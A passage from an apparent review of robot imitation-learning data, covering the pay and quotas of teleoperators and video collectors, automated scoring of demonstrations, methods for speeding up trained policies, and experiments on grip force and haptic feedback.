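Commercial operators work under very different conditions. The Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (June 2026) profiles Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day making robot arms pour the same cup of coffee. He works for Encord, a San Francisco startup that charges clients up to $1,000 for an hour of training data. His colleagues open refrigerators and sort silverware by remote control in the company's mock home. Another firm, Tutor Intelligence, keeps 100 robots in Massachusetts, and people in Boston, Mexico and the Philippines operate them.

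In *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”* (2026), the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体) published interviews with five people in the trade. The title quotes a daily wage of 120 yuan, about $18. Four of the five collected data, but only one of them regularly operated a robot. The others did chores with handheld grippers, a motion-tracking headset or a head-mounted camera. Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026) describes similar work in southern India for the data company Objectways. One worker, a woman in Chennai, films herself slicing mangoes.

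| Place | Equipment | Pay | Daily quota or output | Known grounds for rejection | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hayward, California | Remote-controlled arms | Not reported | Hundreds of pours | Spills; more than three consecutive mistakes within 15 seconds | Miami Herald |
| Beijing | Headset and robot | Salary plus bonus | About 200 simple episodes in an afternoon | Not reported | 钛媒体 |
| Shanxi | Headset and handheld grippers | 120 yuan a day, 135 on the late shift | At least 3 valid hours, 85% accuracy | Irregular movements, unclear picture, poor light | 钛媒体 |
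| Guangzhou | Headset, later also a glove | 100 yuan a day, later 150 | Usually 3 to 4 valid hours | Hands not fully in the picture | 钛媒体 |
| Chongqing | Head camera, at home | About 5,000 yuan a month | 3 to 4 valid hours | Framing, light, size of the movements | 钛媒体 |
| Chennai | Phone on the head, at home | 250 rupees an hour | Not reported | An alarm sounds when the hands leave the picture | Dawn |

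Training is short. The Beijing operator learned the job in two or three days, after an interview that tested coordination. The Shanxi worker, a 22-year-old with a summer job, had two days of training. Later, the company expected newcomers to match experienced staff after one day. Many people there quit within two weeks. With turnover that high, a good part of the data must come from beginners, who tend to hesitate more than experienced operators.

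At the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, a trainer named Chen gets about three and a half hours of usable data from an eight-hour shift and spends the rest correcting movements and repeating trials, according to *Robot "teachers" preparing China's humanoids for real-world jobs*. Xinhua's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026) reports that a center in Wuhan, the capital of Hubei, employs 40 trainers and generates more than 20,000 usable pieces of data a day, or about 500 per trainer. If a piece is an episode and Chen's three and a half hours are typical, each lasts about 25 seconds, which is close to DROID's average. But Xinhua does not define a piece, and it could equally mean a short clip cut from a longer recording.

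### Instructions about care and the pull of quotas

In these reports, demonstrations are rejected for problems with the result, the prescribed steps or the picture. An Objectways worker who gets the timing or order of steps wrong has to start again, according to Particle.news' *Behind the Humanoid Robot Hype*, a summary of Los Angeles Times reporting. None of the reports mentions a rule about how hard to grip, how fast to move near something fragile or how far to stay from other people. These companies do not publish their manuals, so such rules may exist. Chen says there is no ready-made textbook for training robots.

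Encord's rule about spills comes closest to an instruction about care. When Flores spills coffee, he deletes the recording. The rule doesn't specify a speed, but it can still make the robot slower. Suppose half of all pours are fast, and 30 percent of fast pours spill compared with 5 percent of slow ones. Then 58 percent of the remaining pours are slow. The rule also leaves the robot with no example of what to do after a spill. Small mistakes may remain in the data, since Flores describes an episode as bad data when it has more than three in a row within 15 seconds.

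None of these sources compares operators under different pay schemes, so the effect of quotas on their movements can only be inferred. The Shanxi company counts valid hours, rejects clips shorter than two minutes and pays bonuses to the workers who record the most, so a worker gains nothing by folding a shirt quickly. A center that counts finished episodes, as the one in Wuhan may do, gives its workers a reason to hurry. Two companies could therefore train robots to do the same task at different speeds without either specifying a speed. Neither scheme rewards a gentle grip unless a rough one would ruin the episode.

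Reviewers do not enforce every rule strictly, and the Shanxi worker noticed that some irregular movements passed review. *给人形机器人当老师，撑起一个百亿市场* (Gao 高, 2026), a Chinese report on the industry, reports that buyers largely decide what counts as valid data and that less than 30 percent of crowdsourced recordings are usable. One supplier in the report says it raised its usable share to about 80 percent by collecting data on site, checking it in three rounds and recording where each item came from. These figures come from people who sell the data, and each may define "usable" differently.

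A policy can learn operators' habits even when no rule covers them. The Beijing operator sometimes squeezes the gripper on nothing without noticing, and she says the resulting model's gripper also twitches for no reason. Her company does require operators to start with both hands level in front of the body, but some of her colleagues hold theirs higher, and she says the robot has learned to start higher too. This is one worker's impression of her employer's robot, without measurements or a comparison policy. If she is right, the robot learned what the operators did even when they departed from the company's written rule.

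### How software scores a demonstration

Operators often learn only whether an episode succeeded, and its other faults may go unnoticed until much later. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that examines each episode as soon as it ends and tells the operator what to change. The team, at Siemens, tested it on a humanoid robot that follows the operator's hand movements.

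Every 2.5 seconds, a vision-language model compares a few frames with pictures from an expert's attempt and estimates which planned subtask the robot is on and how much of it is complete. In a task with four subtasks, being halfway through the third counts as 62.5 percent complete. If the estimate falls for a while or jumps back to an earlier subtask, the system flags an anomaly.

Four further measures come from the recorded movements. One is the share of time that the commands spend near the limits of their range, where the robot has little room left to correct itself. Stalling is the share of steps with almost no movement. Gripper chatter is the number of times per second that the gripper switches between open and closed. The last measure, log dimensionless jerk, captures how unsteady the motion is:

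$$\mathrm{LDLJ} = \log\left(\frac{T^3}{v_{\max}^2}\int_0^T \|\dddot{x}(t)\|^2\,dt\right)$$

Here $T$ is the episode's duration, $v_{\max}$ its top speed and $\dddot{x}$ the jerk, the rate at which the acceleration of the joints changes. A higher value means rougher motion. The system converts each of the four measures to a subscore $\phi_k$ between 0 and 1 and takes a weighted average, which gives a quality score out of 10:

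$$q = 10\cdot\frac{\sum_k w_k\,\phi_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

A language model then combines the score, the flagged moments and the progress record into written advice. In one episode, the robot successfully passed an object from one hand to the other, but the system flagged both arms for stretching close to their joint limits.

Narayanan and colleagues first ran the system on 100 episodes that an expert had judged, 72 of them successes and 28 failures. It flagged 26 as failures, 24 of them correctly. It missed four, mostly because something blocked the camera's view or the error was too subtle. Analyzing a 50-second episode took 43 seconds, or about 20 if the analysis started while the operator was still working. A human reviewer needed 15 seconds. The detection counts show that the system can usually distinguish failure from success, but not that an episode scoring 9 is better training material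 than one scoring 7.

Three novices then took part in a pilot study. On the handover task, the one who received feedback averaged a score of 9.4 and succeeded in 87 percent of attempts. The two without feedback scored 8.2 and 5.6, and succeeded in 67 and 53 percent. With so few people, the gap could come from differences in talent. The same system that coached one novice also graded all three, and the study defined success as three errors or fewer. The coached novice was not the fastest, taking 51 seconds on average while one of the others took 45. Narayanan and colleagues leave the effect on trained policies to future work.

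The score does reward some recognizable norms, such as steady movement, decisive grasps and a comfortable posture. It could also detect the Beijing operator's habit of squeezing on nothing. The team sets the thresholds for each task from expert demonstrations, so other operators are measured against the experts' habits.

A rushed reach scores as well on smoothness as a slow one if its shape is the same. Playing a movement at twice the speed multiplies the squared jerk by 64 and halves the time over which it accumulates, so the integral grows 32-fold. The measure multiplies this integral by $T^3$, which shrinks to an eighth, and divides it by $v_{\max}^2$, which quadruples, so the changes cancel exactly.

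The score also omits force. The chatter measure records the gripper only as open or closed, so it would not distinguish the gentle grip from the crushing grip in the light-bulb experiment. The score does not include distance to people, and it would reflect damage only if the damage disturbed the progress estimate. The stalling measure can even penalize caution. When an operator waits for a colleague to take a hand off the table, the wait adds motionless steps to the episode, and its score may fall. If a developer then kept only high-scoring episodes, the policy would be trained on fewer examples of waiting.

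### Handheld grippers and first-person video

Much of the new data comes from people who never operate a robot. Rest of World reports that developers around the world have been collecting more first-person video since the beginning of 2026, because teleoperation is slow and expensive and rarely covers the variety of real homes. The online retailer JD.com plans to generate 10 million hours of robot training data in two years, nearly 29,000 times as much as DROID contains, with help from up to 600,000 workers from inside and outside the company. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports on a startup that hires gig workers to film physical work and says that three frontier AI labs are among its customers.

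Teleoperation is still in use, but its role is changing. Gao reports that leading Chinese technology and robot companies use about 80 percent robot-free data for broad pretraining and 20 percent precise data from real robots for fine-tuning. Xiaomi similarly uses mostly handheld recordings and a smaller share from robots. Teleoperation sites are still opening. The Miami Herald counts more than 40 state-owned robot data centers in China, and China Daily (2026) describes plans for a site in Fujian where operators would guide robots around the clock while sensors capture pressure as well as movement. If the site operates as planned, its recordings will include information about contact that DROID's field list lacks.

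The companies have reasons to keep both teleoperation data and first-person video. Shi, Peng and colleagues point out in *Unlocking In-the-Wild Loco-Manipulation with Robot-Free Egocentric Demonstration* that hardware and safety limits confine teleoperation to the laboratory, while a person with a camera can work anywhere. But video of a bare hand doesn't show how hard the fingers press or which commands would make a robot do the same. Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told Rest of World that it is still "very unproven" whether teleoperation data and first-person video can produce robots that function in arbitrary environments.

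Human video records the habits of people working in their usual surroundings. Hadid and Khandekar (2026) report in *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* that Indian factory workers are being asked to wear cameras on the job, and DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) reports that thousands wear them. JD.com's project includes staff at an elderly care center and workers on a kiwifruit farm. These people can feel what they touch, and no headset slows them down, but the production line may influence their pace as much as their own judgement does. A robot trained on video of a factory worker hurrying to keep up with the line could later show the same haste in a kitchen.

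Filming also changes the work. The Indian app's alarm pushes people to keep their hands in view of the camera. A woman in Shandong told Rest of World that her apartment is now spotless because she cleans it for the camera every day. Some of her recordings presumably show her wiping surfaces that are already clean, so someone learning from them would see the motion of scrubbing with little of the pressure that real dirt requires. The Chongqing worker found that handheld grippers, which weighed over half a kilogram each, made her movements clumsy. She later switched to a head camera.

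Robot-free data can also carry human habits that are sensible for people but useless to a robot. Zhou Xinghao, an executive at a Chinese data company, told Gao about collectors who tended to blow on their tea after picking up the cup. The model treated blowing as a necessary part of picking up a cup, and since the robot could not blow, it paused every time it picked one up, even when the cup was empty.

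## Experiments on speed and where a robot's pace comes from

Changing the control device can nearly triple the time an operator takes to demonstrate the same task. In *RISE*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2024) recorded 50 demonstrations of a robot putting a cup into a larger one, with operators guiding the gripper through a haptic device. They recorded 50 more with a keyboard, where each key moved or turned the gripper in one direction. Demonstrations averaged 17 seconds with the haptic device and 46 with the keyboard.

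However, a policy may never learn that slowness, because behavior cloning learns from recorded steps rather than elapsed time. The keyboard episodes averaged only 30 recorded steps, compared with 103 for the haptic device. If the robot ran both kinds of step at the same rate, the policy trained on keyboard data would finish sooner, even though the keyboard operators took almost three times as long. Wang and colleagues do not report how long their policies took. Their policy succeeded more often after training on the haptic demonstrations, in 10 of 10 trials compared with 8 of 10 for the keyboard.

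Teleoperation is slower than working by hand, even with practice. *DemoSpeedup* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports that people with over 100 hours of experience still struggled to control robot arms as fluently as their own hands. The paper attributes this to blocked views, the missing sense of touch, equipment delays and the differences between human and robot bodies.

A robot arm can often move faster than its operator moves it. Li, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit*, examined RoboMimic, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks with human demonstrations. The operators used between a third and two thirds of the movement that the controller allows in each step. A machine-generated policy on the same tasks used nearly all of it.

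### Borrowing the pace of handheld demonstrations

Moon and colleagues tried to speed up slow recordings from DROID to match the pace of the faster contributors to FastUMI-100K, a public dataset of handheld demonstrations. DROID's teleoperators and the FastUMI-100K contributors moved along different paths, so software cannot copy the timings directly. A network called the speed prior therefore learns from both datasets how fast people move along a given piece of path.

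The software first divides each path into pieces 2 centimetres long, counting rotation and gripper movement as distance, as described earlier. The network takes as input a 32-centimetre window of path, the wrist-camera images along it, the written instruction and a label marking the episode as teleoperated or handheld. For each piece, it assigns a probability to each of 256 speed ranges between 1 millimetre and 5 metres per second. The median of this distribution is a typical pace, and the 0.99 quantile is a pace that only about 1 recording in 100 would exceed.

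To retime a DROID episode, the software asks for the handheld pace along the teleoperator's path. This gives a speed $\hat v(s)$ at each distance $s$ along the path, and a new clock:

$$\hat t(s) = \int_0^s \frac{ds'}{\hat v(s')}$$

The path stays the same, but the arm reaches each point at a new time, and pauses disappear.

The images also show how an episode was made, so switching the label from "teleoperated" to "handheld" is not enough to retime it. Moon and colleagues therefore hid the images from the network half of the time during training. To retime an episode, they measured how much the label changed the prediction without images, then added that difference to the prediction with images. They also had to remove tracking noise, which differs between handheld devices and robot arms. Without that step, the typical speed-up for DROID was 1.56 times instead of 1.28, so noise could easily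 have been mistaken for people moving faster.

The two groups of demonstrators differ most around grasps and releases. The table gives median speeds in episodes the network had not seen, and how much the handheld label speeds up DROID paths.

| Distance to the nearest opening or closing of the gripper | DROID, teleoperated | FastUMI-100K, handheld | Speed-up of DROID paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 16 cm (transit) | 228 mm/s | 274 mm/s | 1.28× |
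| 12 to 16 cm | 192 mm/s | 269 mm/s | 1.32× |
| 6 to 10 cm | 155 mm/s | 230 mm/s | 1.39× |
| 2 to 4 cm | 103 mm/s | 184 mm/s | 1.57× |

Teleoperators do not always slow down near objects. In the RoboMimic data, Li and colleagues found that operators' speed far from the object was between 0.88 and 1.33 times their speed near it. This may be partly because the operators worked in simulation, where knocking something over does no damage.

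Moon and colleagues retimed all of DROID with the median clock, which shortened episodes by a factor of 1.54, and fine-tuned π0.5 on the result. The policy also learned to predict the pace of higher quantiles, so an engineer could choose a faster setting at run time. They tested it on RoboLab, a simulated benchmark of 120 tasks, with 10 attempts at each. An attempt fails if it runs past the time limit, so speed alone can raise the success rate. Playing the default policy's actions faster raised success from 46.2% to 53.3% at 1.9 times the original speed, with no further improvement at higher speeds. The retimed policy reached 60.8% at 2.4 times the original speed.

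At that speed, the retimed policy also moved with about half the jerk of the default policy played 2.5 times as fast. It was still much rougher than the default policy at its original speed, with nearly four times the integrated squared jerk. Peak hand speed rose from 0.30 to 0.52 metres per second. Because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, the arm carried about three times as much energy at its peak, which matters if it hits something.

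### Training on only the fastest episodes

Keeping only the fast episodes is a simpler way to get fast demonstrations than retiming. Moon and colleagues tested this on a real robot with handheld recordings of three tasks, comparing the shortest quarter of the episodes with the full set. They also retimed the full set to match the pace of the shortest quarter. All the policies in the table started from the same checkpoint and ran on the same controller.

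| Training data | Stacking cups | Folding a towel | Trash items binned per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All episodes, original timing | 29 of 30, 6.02 s | 29 of 30, 5.52 s | 444 |
| Shortest quarter, original timing | 9 of 30, 7.14 s | 18 of 30, 5.41 s | 348 |
| All episodes, retimed (median) | 29 of 30, 4.40 s | 29 of 30, 5.38 s | 600 |
| All episodes, retimed (0.95 quantile) | 29 of 30, 3.50 s | 29 of 30, 4.20 s | 792 |

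Retiming all 412 cup episodes changed their pace without reducing the amount of data, and the policy succeeded just as often. Keeping only the shortest 98 episodes cut success by two thirds. The likely cause is therefore the loss of data, since fast movement itself doesn't explain the failures. Even when the filtered policy succeeded, it took over a second longer than the policy trained on all the episodes, perhaps because a robot that has learned a task badly needs more corrections.

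The comparison can't show whether the number of episodes or their variety mattered. The shortest episodes may be the ones in which the cups stood close together, so a policy trained on them would have few examples of the harder layouts. Training a policy on 98 random episodes would help separate the two effects, but Moon and colleagues did not do this.

It is harder to explain the DROID result mentioned earlier, in which demonstrations 1.5 times as fast produced a policy only 1.07 times as fast. The filter kept 16,609 of 74,546 episodes, and in RoboLab the resulting policy succeeded no more often than the default. The paper and its appendices do not explain this, and again there was no random subset of the same size for comparison. Too little data could make a policy hesitate, which would offset some of the speed it had learned. But 16,609 episodes are a lot, so a shortage of data seems less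 likely to fully explain the result here than it does for 98.

Another possibility is that the filter selected fast situations more than fast habits. The speed prior could explain 97% of the variation in average speed between DROID episodes using the path, images and instruction, so fast episodes look different from slow ones. A policy trained on the fast episodes could learn to move fast in those kinds of scene and return to an ordinary pace in RoboLab's unfamiliar ones. Retiming avoids this problem because it speeds up the recorded movements in every scene. Comparing fast and slow demonstrations of the same task in the same place could test this idea.

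The starting point may also have influenced the policies' pace, since both began from a version of π0.5 that had already learned DROID at its original pace. It can't have fixed the pace completely, because the retimed policy still became faster. On a real robot, without further training, the retimed policy put 377 bananas an hour into a tray on its median clock, compared with 232 for the default policy.

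### Speeding up where precision seems not to matter

The speed prior needs faster people to copy. DemoSpeedup looks for slack in the slow demonstrations themselves, on the theory that operators act alike when a movement has to be precise and vary when it doesn't. Guo and colleagues first train a policy on the original recordings. At each recorded moment, this policy generates many possible actions, and the software measures how spread out they are by their entropy, roughly

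$$\hat H = -\sum_i \hat p(a_i)\,\log \hat p(a_i)$$

where $\hat p(a_i)$ is the estimated density of action $a_i$. Stretches with low entropy count as precise and get a mild speed-up, while the rest get a larger one. A new policy then trains on the accelerated data.

In 11 simulated tasks, a widely used policy called ACT succeeded in 77% of attempts when trained on the original demonstrations, and in 82% when trained on the accelerated ones, which also made it finish 2.1 times as fast. The choice of where to speed up made a large difference. When ACT had to pass a cube from one arm to the other, tripling the speed everywhere gave 47% success, while DemoSpeedup gave 81% with slightly shorter episodes. On a real two-armed robot, the average time to sort yoghurt bottles fell from 57 seconds to 20, and successes rose from 29 to 31 out of 40 attempts.

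Entropy can detect some forms of care. In one recording, it marked as precise the moment when the operator drew the gripper back from a plate without knocking it over, although nothing was touching the plate. But entropy measures agreement between operators, and they can disagree about care. If half of them carry a full glass slowly and half carry it quickly, the method may classify the movement as casual and speed it up because the actions vary. It could also classify hesitation as precise if every operator hesitates because of a blurry headset.

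High entropy can also occur where there is little time to save. Li and colleagues built their own version of the method and applied it to a task where the robot moves a can into a bin. The operators varied most while carrying the can quickly, already near the controller's limit. Speeding up those stretches worked much worse than speeding up the whole demonstration by half.

*SAIL* (Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) leaves the demonstrations at their original pace and plays the policy's actions faster. It slows down when the gripper is about to open or close, or when the motion looks complex. It trains the policy to predict the positions the arm actually reached instead of those the operator commanded, and uses a stiffer controller to follow them. In simulation, it lifted a block four times as fast as the demonstrators without a failure. It was only 1.18 times as fast at fitting a square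 nut over a peg, which demands more precision.

On two real robots, Arachchige and colleagues compared SAIL with a plain policy played at five times its normal rate. SAIL usually succeeded more often. For instance, it packed chicken successfully in 9 of 10 attempts, while the plain policy succeeded in 4 of 10. The plain policy sometimes dropped fruit or hit other cups. SAIL did worse at wiping a board, with 7 successes against 9, and the researchers suggest that SAIL's stiff controller handled sustained contact poorly. At higher speeds in simulation, a robot could accidentally throw a can out of the workspace.

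### Pace as a command

*TempoVLA* (Jing, Nie and colleagues, 2026) trains one policy to work at several speeds. The software doubles the speed of a demonstration by adding together each pair of consecutive movements, and halves it by splitting each movement in two. The instruction then states the speed, such as 1.5 times the normal pace. Speed labels in π0.7 also let an engineer request a pace, but TempoVLA creates its fast and slow examples from the same recordings.

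On LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, the policy followed moderate speed commands well. When told to move at half speed, it ran at 0.52 times the normal pace, and when told to move at 1.25 times, it ran at 1.19. Its success rates at these two settings were 95.0% and 97.4%, compared with 96.7% for an ordinary policy. When told to double its speed, it reached only 1.58 times the normal pace, and its success rate dropped to 89.4%.

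Jing and colleagues also let GPT-4o, an older multimodal model from OpenAI, choose the speed from camera images while a real arm worked. They encouraged it in the prompt to go fast when the risk was low, but it mostly chose normal speed or 1.25 times that. The arm succeeded in 96% of 50 attempts, compared with 88% at a constant normal speed. The difference is four attempts, so it could be chance. If the gain is real, a model without access to the demonstrations added useful caution that the operators' pacing lacked.

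Changing a robot's pace may not require retraining its policy. *TempoBridge* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) attaches a small module to a trained policy. The module detects words about tempo from the policy's internal activations and scales the movements accordingly. On LIBERO, the tempo success rate rose from 52.6% to 89.7% without new demonstrations.

### The controller's part in the pace

A robot's pace also depends on the controller, the software that turns the policy's target positions into motor commands. Moon and colleagues ran the same towel-folding policy, trained on the original timing, with two controllers. It succeeded in 4 of 30 attempts with the standard controller and in 29 of 30 with their own, which plans each movement within the arm's limits.

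Those limits may also explain why accelerated training so often fails at two or three times the original speed. In Li and colleagues' simulated setup, the controller can move the hand at most 5 centimetres along each axis per step. If retiming merges two movements of 4 centimetres into one of 8, the robot moves only 5 and ends up short of the position in the training data. On the can task, 30% of the merged commands exceeded the limit at 1.5 times the original speed, and the retrained policy succeeded in 87% of attempts. At triple speed, 72% of commands exceeded it and success fell to 1%.

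Li and colleagues therefore merge movements only while the total stays within the limit. This made the can demonstrations 1.25 times as fast, and the retrained policy succeeded in 96% of attempts, compared with 92% at the original pace. With a small pretrained VLA, however, success fell from 87% to 71% under the same rule. All of these results come from simulation.

### Whether slowness is waste or caution

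These methods treat a slow movement as wasteful if the robot can do the task without it. The results for cups, towels and bananas mostly support this, since policies often kept their success rates at higher speeds. But those tests could not show whether moving slowly had protected anything, because a robot that hit a banana hard and still got it into the tray would count as having succeeded.

The speed prior speeds the robot up most near grasps, where care would matter most. People with a handheld gripper can feel what it touches, so they may have less reason to slow down there. A teleoperator often can't feel the object, and neither can π0.5 in these experiments, because its inputs are camera images and joint positions. With the prior, the robot therefore moves at a pace set by people who could feel the object. The teleoperators' slower pace may have suited the robot better, even if their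 equipment caused it.

The way researchers score speed can also favor haste. Arachchige and colleagues introduced a measure called throughput with regret, which Moon and colleagues also use. In successes per minute, it comes to

$$60\left(p\,m - \frac{1-p}{L}\right)$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts that succeed, $m$ is the average of one divided by the time taken in seconds, over the successful attempts, and $L$ is the time limit in seconds. With a limit of 10 seconds, a robot that always succeeds in 6 seconds scores 10. A robot that takes 3 seconds and fails 38% of the time scores slightly higher. Every failure costs the same, whether the robot runs out of time or throws the can.

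Only one of these acceleration studies reports contact force in newtons. Yamane, Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Refinement of Accelerated Demonstrations via Incremental Iterative Reference Learning Control*, had a robot replay a demonstration of putting a peg in a hole, correcting its errors as the speed rose from double to ten times the original. They then trained a policy on the fastest replays. It succeeded in every trial. The force averaged 6.1 newtons from the starting position used in training, and 6.3 and 7.2 newtons from positions 3 centimetres to either side. Policies trained on demonstrations refined without the gradual increase in speed pressed somewhat harder.

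Yamane and colleagues give no force figure for the original speed, so we can't tell from their data whether going faster made the robot press harder. They report root-mean-square forces over a whole attempt, so a brief, hard knock might not show up. They also tried the kind of stiff position control that SAIL relies on, and the protective stop triggered as soon as the robot touched something.

A related simulation study, *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026), examines grasp quality by testing for force closure, meaning that the fingers hold an object so it can't slip out in any direction. All 414 grasps without force closure failed, across six policies and a range of speeds. Two of the policies succeeded every time at normal speed but differed substantially when they ran faster, so a perfect score at the demonstrators' pace doesn't show that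 a policy can safely go faster.

None of these studies measured damage to objects or how comfortable people felt near the faster robot. Guo and colleagues write that slow robots could be a problem in caring for babies and elderly people. In their conveyor-belt test, a person kept loading bags while the robot worked, but the researchers recorded only the robot's successes and time. Moon and colleagues write that using their robots near people would require additional safety validation.

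## Experiments on force and gentle handling

Most teleoperated robots take position commands. To press on a table, an operator has to command the robot's hand to move to a point below the tabletop. The table stops the hand, and the remaining distance to the target determines the force, just as the commanded width determines how hard a gripper squeezes. The operator usually can't feel these forces, and on camera a hand that presses hard looks much like one that rests lightly.

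### How position commands hide force

Many controllers behave like a spring stretched between the commanded position $x_d$ and the actual position $x_c$. For a slow movement, the force is

$$F = k\,(x_d - x_c)$$

where $k$ is the stiffness. *RUMI* uses a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre to convert between force and position on a real robot arm, so each millimetre of gap adds one newton. At that stiffness, an operator who misjudges the height of a table by a centimetre presses on it with 10 newtons, the force that breaks the simulated light bulb. With a controller five times as stiff, the same mistake produces 50 newtons.

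A trained policy makes similar errors. Behavior cloning on position commands penalizes a 2-millimetre error equally in empty air and against a wine glass. Against the glass, that error changes the force by 2 newtons at the lower stiffness and by 10 newtons at the higher one.

*Wrench-ACT* (2026) therefore describes the contact forces in position-based recordings as artifacts of position tracking rather than deliberate commands. Intended grip force is also hard to capture, according to *Learning Force-Regulated Robotic Manipulation with a Low-Cost Tactile-Force-Controlled Gripper* (2026), because most teleoperation devices only let the operator open and close the gripper or set its width. In *Feel the Force* (2025), a robot with an open-or-close gripper twisted and lifted a bottle cap in 11 of 15 attempts, but it often squeezed too hard. Its failures included lifting the whole bottle and damaging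 its own finger pad. A policy that predicted the contact force succeeded in 13 of 15 attempts.

The data contain no record of force if the software saves the positions the hand reached instead of the ones the operator commanded. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *DexForce* with a robot hand whose fingers people moved directly. The recorded position was the same whether a person pressed a fingertip lightly or firmly against a surface. The researchers measured the force with sensors at the base of each finger and moved the target position 4.5 millimetres deeper into the surface for every newton. Policies trained on the adjusted targets succeeded in 76% of attempts across six tasks, such as unscrewing a nut. Policies trained on the unadjusted positions almost never succeeded, even though they also received the force readings as input.

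*RUMI* reports a similar result from demonstrations in which people wiped a whiteboard with a handheld gripper. A policy trained on the recorded path moved the eraser over the drawing but pressed too lightly to remove it, and succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts. When the researchers shifted the path into the board by a centimetre for every 10 newtons measured, the policy succeeded in 16 of 20. Pressing too lightly may be another reason SAIL, the acceleration method that learns from reached positions, did worse than a plain policy at wiping a board.

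Human video doesn't show force either. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Using Contact Wrench Guidance From Human Demonstration*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train robots on recorded hand and object movements. They cannot observe the contact forces, so they compare human and robot grasps by the directions in which each could push. The robot then learns which forces to apply by trial and error in simulation, so any gentleness comes from that training.

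### What operators do without a sense of contact

The full results of the light-bulb experiment show how operators' grips changed when they could not feel contact. The policy with haptic feedback learned from about 100 demonstrations covering both objects. Each row of the table covers 100 rollouts.

| Object and condition | Operators' average grip | Policy's average grip | Successful rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
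| Bulb, with haptic feedback | 5.66 N | 5.42 N | 94 |
| Block, with haptic feedback | 22.82 N | 19.86 N | 97 |
| Bulb, without haptic feedback | 18.46 N | Not reported | 0 |
| Block, without haptic feedback | 15.83 N | 13.67 N | 99 |

Operators gripped the block four times as hard as the bulb when they had feedback, but gripped the bulb harder than the block when they did not. Without feedback, they could still see which object they were holding and presumably still wanted to keep the bulb intact, but their demonstrations no longer reflected that preference.

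The weaker grip was enough to hold the block, so the firmer policy was squeezing harder than necessary. If the block had dented easily, demonstrations from operators with feedback would have taught rougher handling than those from operators without it, and the success rate would not have included the damage.

The experiment was run in simulation. Operators with touch feedback also commanded a force instead of a width, so some of the improvement may come from the better command rather than the feedback.

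*PACE* (2026) avoids this problem by switching only the feedback on and off, with the same operator, device and task setup. The task was to insert a plug, where clearances can be as small as 0.1 millimetres and the pins disappear from view near the end. With feedback, the demonstrations contained fewer extreme forces. Their force curves were also more alike, with an average correlation between two demonstrations of 0.67, compared with 0.54 without feedback.

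*ACE-F* (Yan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) measures how force feedback during demonstrations affects the trained policies. The control arm estimates contact from the gap between the robot's target and actual positions, so it needs no force sensor. It reduces the feedback when the robot moves fast, because fast movement also widens the gap. For each of three simulated tasks, operators recorded 50 demonstrations with the feedback on and 50 with it off. The policies received only camera images and joint positions, so the feedback could help them only by changing the demonstrations.

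| Task | Operators' success, feedback on / off | Policy's success, feedback on / off |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting a block | 96% / 96% | 95% / 60% |
| Stacking two blocks | 95.8% / 72% | 52.6% / 30% |
| Wiping a table | 100% / 76% | 75% / 65% |

Operators lifted the block equally often with or without force feedback, but their demonstrations with feedback made much better training data. Yan and colleagues suggest that the actions in those demonstrations were more consistent. The wiping result is weaker. Judging from the percentages, each policy probably had about 20 attempts, so the difference would be two attempts. Operators without feedback sometimes pressed into the table until one of the arm's joints reached its limit, which was the main cause of failure in that task. The results show that force feedback can produce more capable policies, but not that those policies are gentler, because Yan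 and colleagues did not measure how hard the policies pressed.

*HapCompass* (2026) reports that, on a single task, a policy trained on demonstrations with haptic feedback produced lower peak forces and torques than the baseline and succeeded in 90% of attempts, compared with 60%. That policy also adjusted its position in response to the forces it sensed, so its gentleness depended on both its training data and its sensors.

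Operators without feedback sometimes press too hard and sometimes too lightly. In *HapticWorld* (2026), people collected demonstrations in a simulator learned from real robot data, and without feedback their forces strayed both above and below the normal range. The *RUMI* operators gripped a bulb too hard, but gripped a block less firmly than they did when they could feel it. A developer therefore can't correct such data by reducing every force by the same amount.

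### What the policy itself has to feel

A careful operator eases off when the force rises. A policy trained on that demonstration can reliably do the same only if its inputs indicate when the force is rising.

In *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing*, Brouwer, Citron and colleagues (2025) tested this with a robot that pulled a red box or can out of a packed cabinet. The shelf held 25 to 28 other objects, so the arm almost always had to push some aside. To decide what counted as gentle, the researchers drove the robot into a plastic cup and a cardboard tea box until each cracked, buckled or tore. From these tests they set limits of 26 newtons for the overall force and 6 newtons at any one point on the touch sensors.

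Operators saw the forces on a screen, and a red warning appeared at 80% of either limit. If they exceeded a limit, allowing for a reaction time of 0.8 seconds, the demonstration ended and they had to repeat it. All 100 demonstrations therefore satisfied an explicit rule about force. The rule was not especially strict, because the limits were close to the forces that had damaged the test objects.

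Brouwer and colleagues trained four policies on these demonstrations, varying only which force readings each could use, and tested each policy on 40 new arrangements. The policy with both the arm's force estimate and the touch sensors succeeded 80% more often than the one with neither. The researchers also counted how often the robot moved less than half a centimetre in the 0.8 seconds after exceeding a limit. This happened 412 times with the policy that had no force readings and 22 times with the policy that had both. Since both policies learned from the same demonstrations, the difference came from their force readings.

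The researchers suspect causal confusion, the problem described earlier in which a policy learns the wrong cue. If an operator often moved right in response to pressure on the left while a yellow box happened to be in view, a policy without force readings may learn to move right whenever it sees the box.

Adding a sensor doesn't guarantee that the policy will use it. In *FACTR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a control arm with motors that pass the forces on the robot back to the operator. In a user study, the task completion rate was 64.7% higher than with an arm without motors, although the motorized arm also supported its own weight, which made it easier to use. They then trained policies on demonstrations collected with the feedback on. With unfamiliar objects, a policy that used only cameras succeeded in 21.3% of attempts, while a policy that also received the force on the robot's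 joints succeeded in 61.2%.

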